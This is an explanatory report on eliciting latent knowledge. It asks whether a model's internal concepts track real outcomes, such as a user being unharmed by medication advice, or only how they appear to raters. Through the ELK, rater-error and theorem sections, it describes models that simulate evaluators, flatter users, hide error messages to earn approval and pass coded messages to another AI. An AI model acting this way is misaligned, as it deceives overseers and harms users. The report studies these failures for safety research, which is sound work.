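# Telling a model's concept of a state of affairs from its concept of how that state appears

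## How does a concept of being unharmed differ from a concept of appearing unharmed?

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers layer by layer, and use the result to produce new text. Interpretability researchers try to explain what these models do, often by studying the numbers in the intermediate layers. They have found patterns there that grow stronger when a recognisable subject comes up, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness or unsafe computer code. It is natural to name such a pattern and then treat the name as its meaning.

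Suppose a pattern inside a model is strong when the user is unharmed and weak when the user has come to harm. It may track whether the user is unharmed, or it may track whether the user *appears* unharmed to the people who rate the model's answers during training. A state concept is an internal representation that tracks whether something is the case, while an appearance concept tracks whether an evaluator would judge it to be the case. The evaluator is whatever person, group or program supplies the ratings, and a human evaluator is also called a rater. The two concepts match as long as the evaluator is right, so it is hard to notice when a pattern has been given the wrong name. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem with a diamond that is either safe in its vault or merely looks safe on camera.

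### An assistant that gives medication advice

In one hypothetical case, an assistant answers questions about medicines. A user describes what hurts and what medicines they have at home, the assistant replies, and the chat ends. A rater later reads only the transcript and judges whether the user came to harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a real complaint about such advice, in which a college student's family alleges that he overdosed after following what the chatbot told him about mixing substances.

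Three variables describe the situation.

- U is the state. It is 1 if the user suffers no injury from following the advice, whether during the chat or in the weeks after it, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the evidence the rater sees, which here is the text of the transcript.
- J is the judgement the rater makes on that evidence: 1 for "unharmed", 0 for "harmed".

The weeks in the definition of U matter, because the transcript stops when the chat does and the user's liver does not.

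| | Rater judges "unharmed" (J = 1) | Rater judges "harmed" (J = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **User is unharmed (U = 1)** | The user asks how often to take a common painkiller, gets the dose on the label, takes it and recovers. | The user pastes in a first-person monologue about swallowing too many pills and asks for a shorter version. It is fiction, but the rater reads a cry for help. |
| **User is harmed (U = 0)** | The user takes two medicines with the same active ingredient, thanks the assistant and logs off. The liver injury shows two days later. | The user reports vomiting and confusion after a double dose, and then that an ambulance is on its way. |

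Acetaminophen (paracetamol, or Tylenol) is a common drug that can cause a delayed overdose. It is in more than 600 medicines, according to the FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, and the recommended adult maximum of 4,000 milligrams a day covers all of them together. So a user with flu who has been taking a cold remedy every few hours can pass the limit by adding a prescription painkiller, with an assistant's approval, and write back an hour later that the headache has gone. According to the review *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, patients have either no symptoms or nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain in the first 24 hours. Pain on the upper right side, and sometimes raised liver enzymes, follow between 24 and 72 hours after the dose, and liver dysfunction peaks between 72 and 96 hours. Even a careful rater would miss the harm when reading the user's grateful last message, because there was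 no evidence of it yet.

Schools provide real cases similar to the misread fiction. Gaggle, a company whose software monitors what students write and store on school accounts, sent the district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials there considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). In Vancouver, Washington, a student was sent to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene, according to The Hechinger Report. The evaluator in these cases is a program, but the officials who reviewed the alerts were evaluators too. Their judgement of "non-issue" is still a J, although a much better informed one. If a student in real trouble wrote an essay that looked like homework, the officials could also put that student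 in the wrong cell of the table.

The delayed overdose and the misread monologue are the table's separating cases, meaning situations in which the state and its appearance differ. In the other two cells, representations of U and J give the same answer, so no number of examples from those cells can show whether a pattern in the network represents U or J.

A model can have a more accurate view of whether someone was harmed than the rater does, for two reasons. First, it may have information that the rater lacks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT can draw on web pages that its users never see, although those users still give the thumbs up or thumbs down. An assistant with access to a pharmacy record that the rater can't see would have the same advantage. Second, a model may draw better conclusions from the same text. For example, it might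 infer from two drugs' ingredients that they interact, while a rater who knows no pharmacology would miss this. Together, these advantages make it possible for a model to represent U, but neither guarantees that it does.

### What "appearance" can refer to

The word covers at least three things, and they can differ from one another as well as from the truth.

One kind of appearance is the sensor reading, which is whatever reaches the evaluator before anyone interprets it. For a camera this is the image, and in the medication example it is E, including the line in which the user reports feeling better. Another kind is what an evaluator would believe on that evidence, which depends on the evaluator. The FDA warns that prescription labels do not always spell out acetaminophen and may use an abbreviation such as APAP. If the user has typed "APAP" into the chat, a pharmacist will see the doubled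 ingredient but a lay rater may not, so J differs even though the transcript is the same. A third kind is the rating recorded in the developers' dataset. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button changes the record without changing any belief, and most chats have no record because nobody rates them.

Lang and colleagues keep these apart in a mathematical model of how people rate AI systems. The world passes through a sequence of states $s$. The human sees only observations $o$, and from them forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each sequence that might lie behind what was visible. Let $G(s)$ be how good a sequence really is. The human cannot compute $G(s)$, only its average under the belief, which can be written $V(o)$. When the human compares two histories, the probability of choosing the first is

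$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(V(o) - V(o'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently the human picks the option that seems better. The true state, the observation, the belief and the recorded choice each have a separate place in the formula.

As an invented example, let $G$ be 1 for an unharmed user and 0 for a harmed one, and let $\beta$ be 5. The rater compares the delayed overdose, which seems 95% likely to have ended well, with the misread monologue, which seems only 40% likely to have. The difference in $V$ is 0.55, so the rater prefers the overdose chat about 94% of the time. In the remaining 6%, the recorded choice goes against the rater's own belief. If the rater had known what happened to both users, the difference would have been −1, and the rater would have preferred the overdose chat less than 1% of the time.

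In Lang and colleagues' terms, the delayed overdose produces an overestimation error, because things look better to the human than they are, and the monologue produces an underestimation error. Their example of overestimation is an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages from the user. The installation has failed (state) but the log is clean (observation), so a user who takes a clean log as a sign of success rewards the assistant.

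An appearance concept, as defined above, tracks what an evaluator *would* judge, so it has a value even for chats that no one will ever rate. A network could also contain patterns that don't fit this definition, such as one that responds to polite closing messages or one that tracks the clicking habits of a particular group of raters. On most chats these would be hard to tell from J, just as J is hard to tell from U.

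### How ratings enter a model

Developers first train an assistant's network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score the model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers typically fit a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Whether the user was in fact unharmed affects this stage only through what the raters could see and conclude.

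The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from and how often each kind occurs. Good performance on it is evidence about similar situations, but much weaker evidence about others. To get reliable labels, the developers of the medication assistant might sensibly discard every chat whose outcome the raters could not establish with confidence, but this would also remove most of the delayed overdoses and misread stories.

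### Features and probes

The activity in one layer of a network at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a pattern in this activity that varies with some property. It is often a direction in the space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a neural network's activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a probe for cats. Researchers show the network pictures with and without cats, record its activity each time, and train the classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If it sorts new recordings well, the activity carries information about cats. The researchers must know beforehand which pictures contain cats, which is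 much easier to determine than whether strangers are harmed.

A recent experiment is close to the running example. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the network's activity over the stories for each word, then subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. They then gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with different numbers in place of X, and measured the activity just before the reply. As the claimed dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active (Anthropic, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026).

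The wording stayed almost constant, so the directions respond to what the number implies and not just to alarming vocabulary, which is what the researchers set out to check. The test was not designed to separate danger from apparent danger, and it cannot do so. Nobody had actually taken the drug, but a larger number would make the situation more dangerous if the sentence were true, and it also makes the situation look more dangerous to anyone who reads it. Separating the two would require prompts in which one rises as the other falls, such as a prompt describing a modest dose of a second product that happens to contain the same drug.

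### Three questions that are easily run together

The model might represent both U and J, only one of them, or neither, with some looser mixture ("nothing here sounds alarming") used in place of both. Finding a feature does not settle which of these is true. Chalmers discusses a feature that researchers had labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered its user. He observes that one can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a trait of the model's behaviour and not something the model represents.

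Which concept a reading tool picks out depends as much on the tool and its training examples as on the model. Even if a model represents U and J quite distinctly, a probe built from rated transcripts could pick out J, or a blend of the two. Its builders would still label the probe "user unharmed", and it would work on ordinary chats.

A concept can be active in a model without being part of the model's goal. Chalmers notes that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that even a complete proposition may be something the model takes to be true or something it is trying to bring about. A model might accurately represent that the user with flu is heading for liver damage and still select its replies for how the transcript will look. On everyday questions, such an assistant gives the same advice as one that aims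 at the user's health. But in the flu case, an assistant that aims at U has a reason to ask what is in the painkiller, even if the answer makes the chat read badly, while one that aims at J has a reason to avoid the subject.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A clean probe for U would show that the information is present in the network, but not whether the goal depends on it. Goals are also the hardest of the three to examine, and misreading them does the most harm. In Chalmers's assessment, probing works for belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals unless one already has independent information about what the goals are.

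## Why do the two concepts agree on training data, and can training favour one?

Christiano and colleagues built their diamond example to show that a component trained only on correct labels may still have learned to report appearances. The example has more parts than the medication assistant example, and the argument uses all of them.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with a camera and complicated machinery. People cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People rate samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose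 predicted footage would earn a high rating.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, produces footage as good as one that stops the thief. But the predictor's internal states should differ between these cases, because it must account for the screen to forecast what the covered camera will record.

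Christiano and colleagues want to get this information by attaching a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, so they first let a weak AI run the vault. If this AI tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for people to notice. People label these scenes correctly, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the developers hope that it will keep answering correctly once a much stronger AI runs the vault.

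### Two reporters with the same answers

To see what the reporter might learn, suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and probabilities that govern the dependence. The predictor sets the variables for the past footage and the actions to their known values, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the future footage. Its net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people who label the scenes also have a Bayes net, but theirs has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

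A direct translator searches the predictor's net point by point until it finds the diamond, then gives whichever human option covers that point. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them. If a thief leaves with the diamond behind a convincing screen, the translator answers "inside a robber's pack" and the simulator answers "inside the SmartVault".

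No such thief appears in the training scenes, so the two reporters give the same answer to every question there. They therefore have the same loss, which measures how far answers depart from the labels. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, could arrive at either. The simulator may even be the more natural fit, since people made the labels by watching footage and drawing conclusions from it, and the simulator copies that process.

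Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but see no reason why a method that fails on a Bayes net should succeed on a messier predictor.

### What mislabelled conversations do

So far the labels have been perfect, which the medication assistant's raters are not. Suppose that 10,000 conversations each carry a rater's label, and that the raters misjudged 100 of them. In 80 of those they followed a rule that a network could learn: if the user signs off with thanks, nothing went wrong. The other 20 are slips with no pattern. A state reporter answers according to what happened to the user, and an appearance reporter according to how raters usually judge such a chat. If each does its own job perfectly, they mismatch the labels this often:

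| What the developers do with the labels | Conversations left | State reporter's mismatches | Appearance reporter's mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Discard the 80 errors that follow the rule | 9,920 | 20 | 20 |
| Discard all 100 errors | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct all 100 errors and keep the chats | 10,000 | 0 | 80 |

Training on the raw labels favours the appearance reporter, because the appearance reporter reproduces 80 errors that count against the state reporter. The random slips count against both equally. Discarding the errors removes the appearance reporter's lead but never puts the state reporter ahead, because the two disagree only on the discarded chats. Only correcting the errors puts the state reporter ahead, and that requires finding out what happened to the users whom the raters got wrong, for instance by phoning them all two weeks later.

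The honest reporter and the appearance reporter tie only if the training data is very clean. If a single systematic labelling error survives, the appearance reporter fits one more example than the honest one. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the tolerable error rate is well below one in 10,000, and they consider rates as low as one in a billion for larger datasets. They think this may be achievable. An AI critic could point out how a human label might be wrong, so that people label only what they are still sure of after hearing the objections. Developers could also find the few examples that push the reporter towards the raters' mistakes, then recheck or discard them. Christiano and colleagues focus more on the tie itself, because it would remain even if these methods worked.

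### A theorem about indifferent training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of two rows of the table: the appearance reporter does better when errors follow a rule, and the two reporters tie when there are no errors.

They describe training with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables describe the world, others are decisions, and one is the score that training is meant to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the decision-maker observes that variable. Variables without such an arrow are latent for that decision-maker, who can at best infer them.

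The medication example already has the state U, the evidence E and the rater's judgement J. Let D be the model's answer to "Was the user unharmed?", let X be everything the model observes, and let R be the training score. Arrows run from U to E and from E to J, and the score compares J with D:

$$R = 1 \text{ if } D = J, \qquad R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The model bases D on X, which contains the transcript and perhaps a pharmacy record. No arrow runs directly from U to R, because developers cannot score an answer against a fact they do not observe.

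An answer is truthful if D = U. It is honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable:

$$P_A(U = D \mid X = x) \;\ge\; P_A(U = u \mid X = x) \quad \text{for every value } u,$$

where $P_A$ stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Another wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call. Both are honest and neither is truthful.

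Developers want honesty but can reward only what they believe is true. This would matter little if they always knew the truth, because a model rewarded for being right does best by giving its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues also show that honest answers and true answers are the same when a sufficiently capable model observes enough to settle the question.

Their Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given everything the model observes in some training situation, the most likely judgement differs from the most likely fact:

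$$\arg\max_{y} P(J = y \mid X = x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_{y} P(U = y \mid X = x).$$

Suppose the model can see that a grateful user has doubled a dose. It puts the chance of harm at 90%, and the chance that the rater will mark the chat "unharmed" at 95%. The answer "unharmed" then scores 0.95 points on average, and the honest answer "harmed" scores 0.05. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If raters make twenty across 10,000 chats, any one label has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, so the most likely label is still the true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model (one that picks the highest-scoring answers in all the situations considered) is an evaluation simulator, the general form of the human simulator. One learnable mistake is enough, because they count a model as honest only if all its answers are honest.

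Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator never errs in training. It assumes that the evaluator would err somewhere else, and that the training procedure does not favour any model over another that is equally capable in training. Where the evaluator is always right, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator will accept call for the same answers. A model that always gives the answer the evaluator will accept is therefore also perfect in training by the standard of truth, so the procedure may produce it. Outside training, that model gives a false answer wherever the evaluator would.

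The theorem assigns no probability to that "may", and its conclusion depends mostly on the premise of indifference. Formally, training is indifferent between two models if it could produce either *for all the developers know*. A hidden tendency towards honest models therefore would not refute the theorem, because developers can't count on a tendency they are unaware of. If they could demonstrate one, the theorem would not apply to their training.

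The theorems rest on several further assumptions:

- **The model and the developers share the same variables.** "Unharmed" therefore picks out the same thing for both. The SmartVault has no such luck, because its predictor deals in points in space and its owners in diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. Dropping the assumption makes matters worse: if nothing in the model corresponds to the question, it is unclear what an honest answer would even be.
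- **The model makes no mistakes about what it observes**, though it may draw wrong conclusions from it.
- **Each question asks for the value of one variable**, in unambiguous language, and the model replies with a single best guess instead of a probability.
- **The evaluator has a correct picture of how the world works** and goes wrong only for lack of observations. Friedl and colleagues call this overly optimistic. A rater who has never heard that APAP means acetaminophen already breaks it.
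- **The answer changes nothing except the score.** Theorem 5.1 needs this, but the proof of Theorem 5.2 does not. It suits a reporter that states whether harm occurred, and does not suit the assistant itself, whose advice can cause the harm.
- **No single way of answering is best in all circumstances.** Theorem 5.1 needs this too, and even then it holds for almost all environments and not strictly all.

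Training can avoid the conclusion of Theorem 5.2 by favouring some capable models over others for a reason the developers understand. Developers can also assess a model's internal workings as well as its answers, using probes or methods for detecting when a familiar observation has an unfamiliar cause. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution of either kind. Christiano and colleagues had already tried many such solutions, and had also asked whether better data could remove the evaluator's blind spots.

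### Harder cases and better-informed labels

Christiano and colleagues test each idea through a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training, and a breaker, who looks for a plausible world in which it would fail. One such world is enough to reject the proposal. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

The obvious remedy, given the table, is to train on cases that fool the raters, with labels from someone who knows better. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to trick the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observers happen to think of 12, 17 and 90, rule those out, and conclude that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observers then gets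 the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

But a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check for all hundred flaws also gets it right. Training has then replaced one appearance concept with another based on a better imagined evaluator. This reporter fails when a strong AI uses a flaw that no person would think of, such as a quirk of transistor physics that corrupts the camera's memory. Similarly, if a pharmacist wrote and labelled deceptive chats for the medication assistant, the reporter might learn to report what a careful pharmacist would conclude. For medication advice, this would be a great improvement and perhaps all anyone needs, but it would fall short where the model understands something pharmacists do not.

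The natural next step is to use AI assistants to run experiments, explain the results and teach the operators, who would then produce and label attacks that nobody could have understood before. The breaker replies that gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge directly, and that finding the same knowledge in a form people can follow may take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They want a method that adds little to the computation needed to train the original system, so they count this approach as a failure. A developer willing to use more computation would have less reason to reject it.

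A more speculative scheme searches directly for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the footage best. But the best net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to forecast footage and still not know how to work out from it where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. Someone with the complete code of a simulated world, and a way to watch it run, might recognise which parts of the code are the chairs and the people much faster than they could have written the code. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe a general procedure for recognising the right match, and without one the developers again face two reporters that fit everything they can check.

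Simulated worlds could provide another source of labels, because the programmer of a simulation knows where everything is. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* assessed this idea among the proposals from a public contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The objection was that a reporter might translate directly inside the simulation but not in the real world, unless the simulations were varied and extremely realistic, and nobody can yet build such simulations.

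### Penalties on complexity and computation

If better data only moves the tie elsewhere, developers might try to break it by adding to the loss a penalty that is larger for the human simulator, so that training favours the direct translator when both answer equally well.

Penalising complexity seems likely to favour the direct translator when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, because a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human ones, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. The dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, but the model of people stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

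Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In their example, a predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and infer objects from these counts, such as a group of five cells that travels diagonally. To report on an object, a direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, whereas a human simulator stores only how the object behaves. The stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells in the object and the descriptions of behaviour grow more slowly, so beyond some size the human simulator is simpler and the penalty favours it.

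A penalty on computation time is more promising. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator must work through the human net from the footage to answer even one question. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy for people to reason about, because the simulator then needs little computation while the translator still has to search an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the others, and leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

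They also considered when each reporter can answer. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen tears on camera. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the end of the footage to see whether a person would notice. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the prediction. The breaker's counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. At the moment of tampering, it is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will therefore answer "safe" before the translator can answer.

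Another penalty is for inconsistencies between answers. Two scenes might differ only in how visible the tampering is, and a reporter that mentions tampering only in the visible one would look suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass these checks. This might take so much more computation than honest translation that training would avoid it, and Christiano and colleagues describe their own argument on this point as far from watertight. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

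### Rewarding a reporter for telling identical footage apart

The contest ran in the first two months of 2022, drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One family of entries started from the cases that separate the two concepts. For example, two worlds could produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has it in the other. Only a direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers respond to changes inside the predictor even when the footage stays the same, without anyone needing to know which world is which.

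The Alignment Research Center rejected this because a reporter can vary its answers without tracking the diamond. It could use the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds a person would consider possible given the evidence. In the medication example, a rater who reads a grateful chat might think it 95% likely that the user is fine. A random reporter would answer "unharmed" for about 95 in every 100 such chats and "harmed" for the rest, chosen without regard to who took a double dose. On training chats, where raters are certain, it would match every label.

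Several entrants tried to reward *useful* variation instead. They proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers in some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI succeeds. Random answers would be little help with that. However, a reporter can pass hidden information to the second AI through the wording of its answers, or through its replies to questions that people cannot check. Requiring short, consistent answers makes this harder, but always leaves some facts unconstrained. For example, events on the far side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so a reporter could answer questions about them in code. A rule against irrelevant questions would stop that, but in doubtful scenes the footage doesn't settle even relevant questions such as "Did someone tamper with the camera?" The Alignment Research Center gave prizes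 to entries in this group because defeating them required an additional pessimistic assumption about how easily a reporter could encode information this way.

Sam Marks, another prizewinner, proposed that answers should not change abruptly when the world barely changes. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the film. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, while the translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts. To penalise the abrupt change, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's activity has changed. That measure would fail if the predictor stored its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence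 but greatly changes its meaning.

Other entries propose training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that direct translation is easy, and each later reporter would have to differ as little as possible from the one before. The Alignment Research Center links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a larger change than staying honest. The objection is that a predictor may at some point acquire a completely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then have to learn to translate the new representation from scratch, and adding a human simulator might be a smaller change. The reporter might then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

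### Telling the model who is judging

These arguments are all theoretical, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a different idea on small language models. It begins with evidence that real training favours some concepts over others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and in earlier experiments strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. The errors that remain are often systematic, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, because copying them is an easy way to reduce the loss.

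Their method puts a description of the evaluator into every training example, so that the model learns how its output should depend on who is judging. When the developers use the model, they insert a description of a better evaluator than any that took part in training. In this report's terms, the model learns J as a function of the evaluator, and the developers hope that J will equal U for an ideal evaluator.

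In an experiment on political bias, Harris and colleagues wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts and generated responses from four editorial positions, strongly or moderately progressive and strongly or moderately conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these one-sided texts with no labels, correct labels or shuffled labels. Then they asked for responses to 1,350 unseen pairs under the new label "UNBIASED" and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade them. The share of even-handed responses was 64.8% after training with correct labels, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels.

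The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little less than half of the damage from the biased texts. Harris and colleagues point out that the original model never saw the biased data, so it cannot show whether a method recovers from such data. They also treat the result as only a rough indication, because the grader and the model that wrote the training texts belong to the same family. The result is also difficult to apply to the vault, because the four training positions lie on both sides of neutrality, so "UNBIASED" describes something between them rather than an evaluator who knows more than all of them.

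The other experiment is closer to the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, was given a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Each example was labelled with the evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the user was wrong, the model received 1 point for disagreeing and *s* points for agreeing. When the user was right, it received at least 1 point for agreeing and none for disagreeing. In the final test, the labelled suggestibility was zero.

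| Training | Wrongly agrees with the user | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine training runs per method, and the runs with correct labels differed widely. In six of them the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user much as it had before training.

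The improvement is large, but the training data helped the model more than a SmartVault's could. For every evaluator with *s* below 1, correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing. The model had therefore been trained on the right behaviour under labels such as 0.6 and 0.7, and only had to extend it to zero. The experimenters could also set these rewards because they knew the answers to the sums. In the vault, no evaluator in training can recognise the best tampering, so no label is paired with a correct verdict on it.

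The Alignment Research Center had raised a related objection four years earlier, to contest entries that numbered evaluators from least to most careful and tagged each example with its evaluator's number. A model trained on such data may learn how the examples with each number were produced. If it is then given a number that no real evaluator had, it may treat the tag as an accident. Descriptions in ordinary language could work better than numbers, because a language model's training data includes a great deal about careful and unbiased judges. Testing whether that is enough would take an experiment in which every evaluator in training accepts the same falsehoods, and only the description of a better evaluator could lead the model to reject them.

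## What makes an internal state about the world and not about its signs?

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed, often using the example of a toad. Cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells, become active when a worm crawls past. Their activity seems to represent the worm. But the worm affects the cells only through light and a worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina, and that pattern activates them just as reliably. Why does the activity represent the worm and not the pattern? Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, calls this the distality problem. The worm is the distal (more distant) cause of the activity, and the retinal pattern is a proximal (nearer) cause.

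Similarly, in the medication assistant, the user's health affects what the user types, and those words affect a feature in the network. The feature could represent the user's health or only a certain kind of wording.

What an internal state is about determines what counts as a mistake. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this with marine bacteria that live without oxygen and contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their surroundings also means down, into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske was looking for a natural case of error and decided that this one was ambiguous. The magnets gave a false indication if their function is to indicate where oxygen is absent,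 but they worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Similarly, if a feature stays strong while a grateful user heads for liver damage, it is wrong if it is about the user but right if it is about how the chat reads.

### Causes and correlations

On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Nobody accepts this theory, but most of the others are attempts to repair it. The crude theory gives no reason to say that a state represents the worm rather than the retinal pattern, and it also makes error impossible. Suppose that Joan has a brain state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. The fox is now among the causes, so the state represents "a cat or a small fox" and Joan was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the same way, the assistant's feature could never be wrong, because it would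 mean "the user is unharmed, or has doubled a dose and is thankful".

More recent theories say instead that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical link to. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object with the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that a predator's "bee" state switches on slightly more often for droneflies than for bees. The state would then represent droneflies, and it would make no sense for the predator to avoid them, since they are harmless. They also object that these theories make content depend on how common each insect is, so killing some bees could change what a predator's brain state represents. By the same logic, developers could change what a feature represents by adding a thousand delayed overdoses to their dataset, without changing the network.

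Artiga and Sebastián argue that these theories also favour proximal causes, and a standard inequality in information theory shows why. Let F be the activity of the feature and X, as before, everything the model observes. The user's health U can affect F only through X, so

$$I(F;U) \le I(F;X),$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A rule that picks the strongest link can therefore never prefer the user's health to the text.

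This question matters for interpretability because probing relies on correlations. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of what mental states represent. Under information principles, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, and under use principles, it represents what the behaviour it drives is directed at. Training a probe applies an information principle, while altering a network's activity to see how its output changes applies a use principle. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither kind is enough alone, because information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave several candidates for what a state represents.

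Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also argue that correlation alone cannot determine what a network's activity represents. They cite a recent proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks have more accidental correlations with whatever property a researcher is looking for. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, opens with the complaint that most of their work does not handle this problem.

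### Neander and the potassium insect

Dretske made room for error by proposing that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. In biology, a trait's function is usually what past selection favoured it for, as the heart was favoured for pumping blood. But this doesn't settle what the bacterium's internal state represents, because selection favoured responding to both the magnetic field and the lack of oxygen.

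Karen Neander argued that the toad's internal state represents the worm rather than the retinal pattern, because of an asymmetry in how the toad's visual system evolved. It evolved to respond to retinal patterns because this was a means of responding to worms, not the reverse. Garson restates the asymmetry in terms of information, saying that the pattern carries information about the worm but not the other way round.

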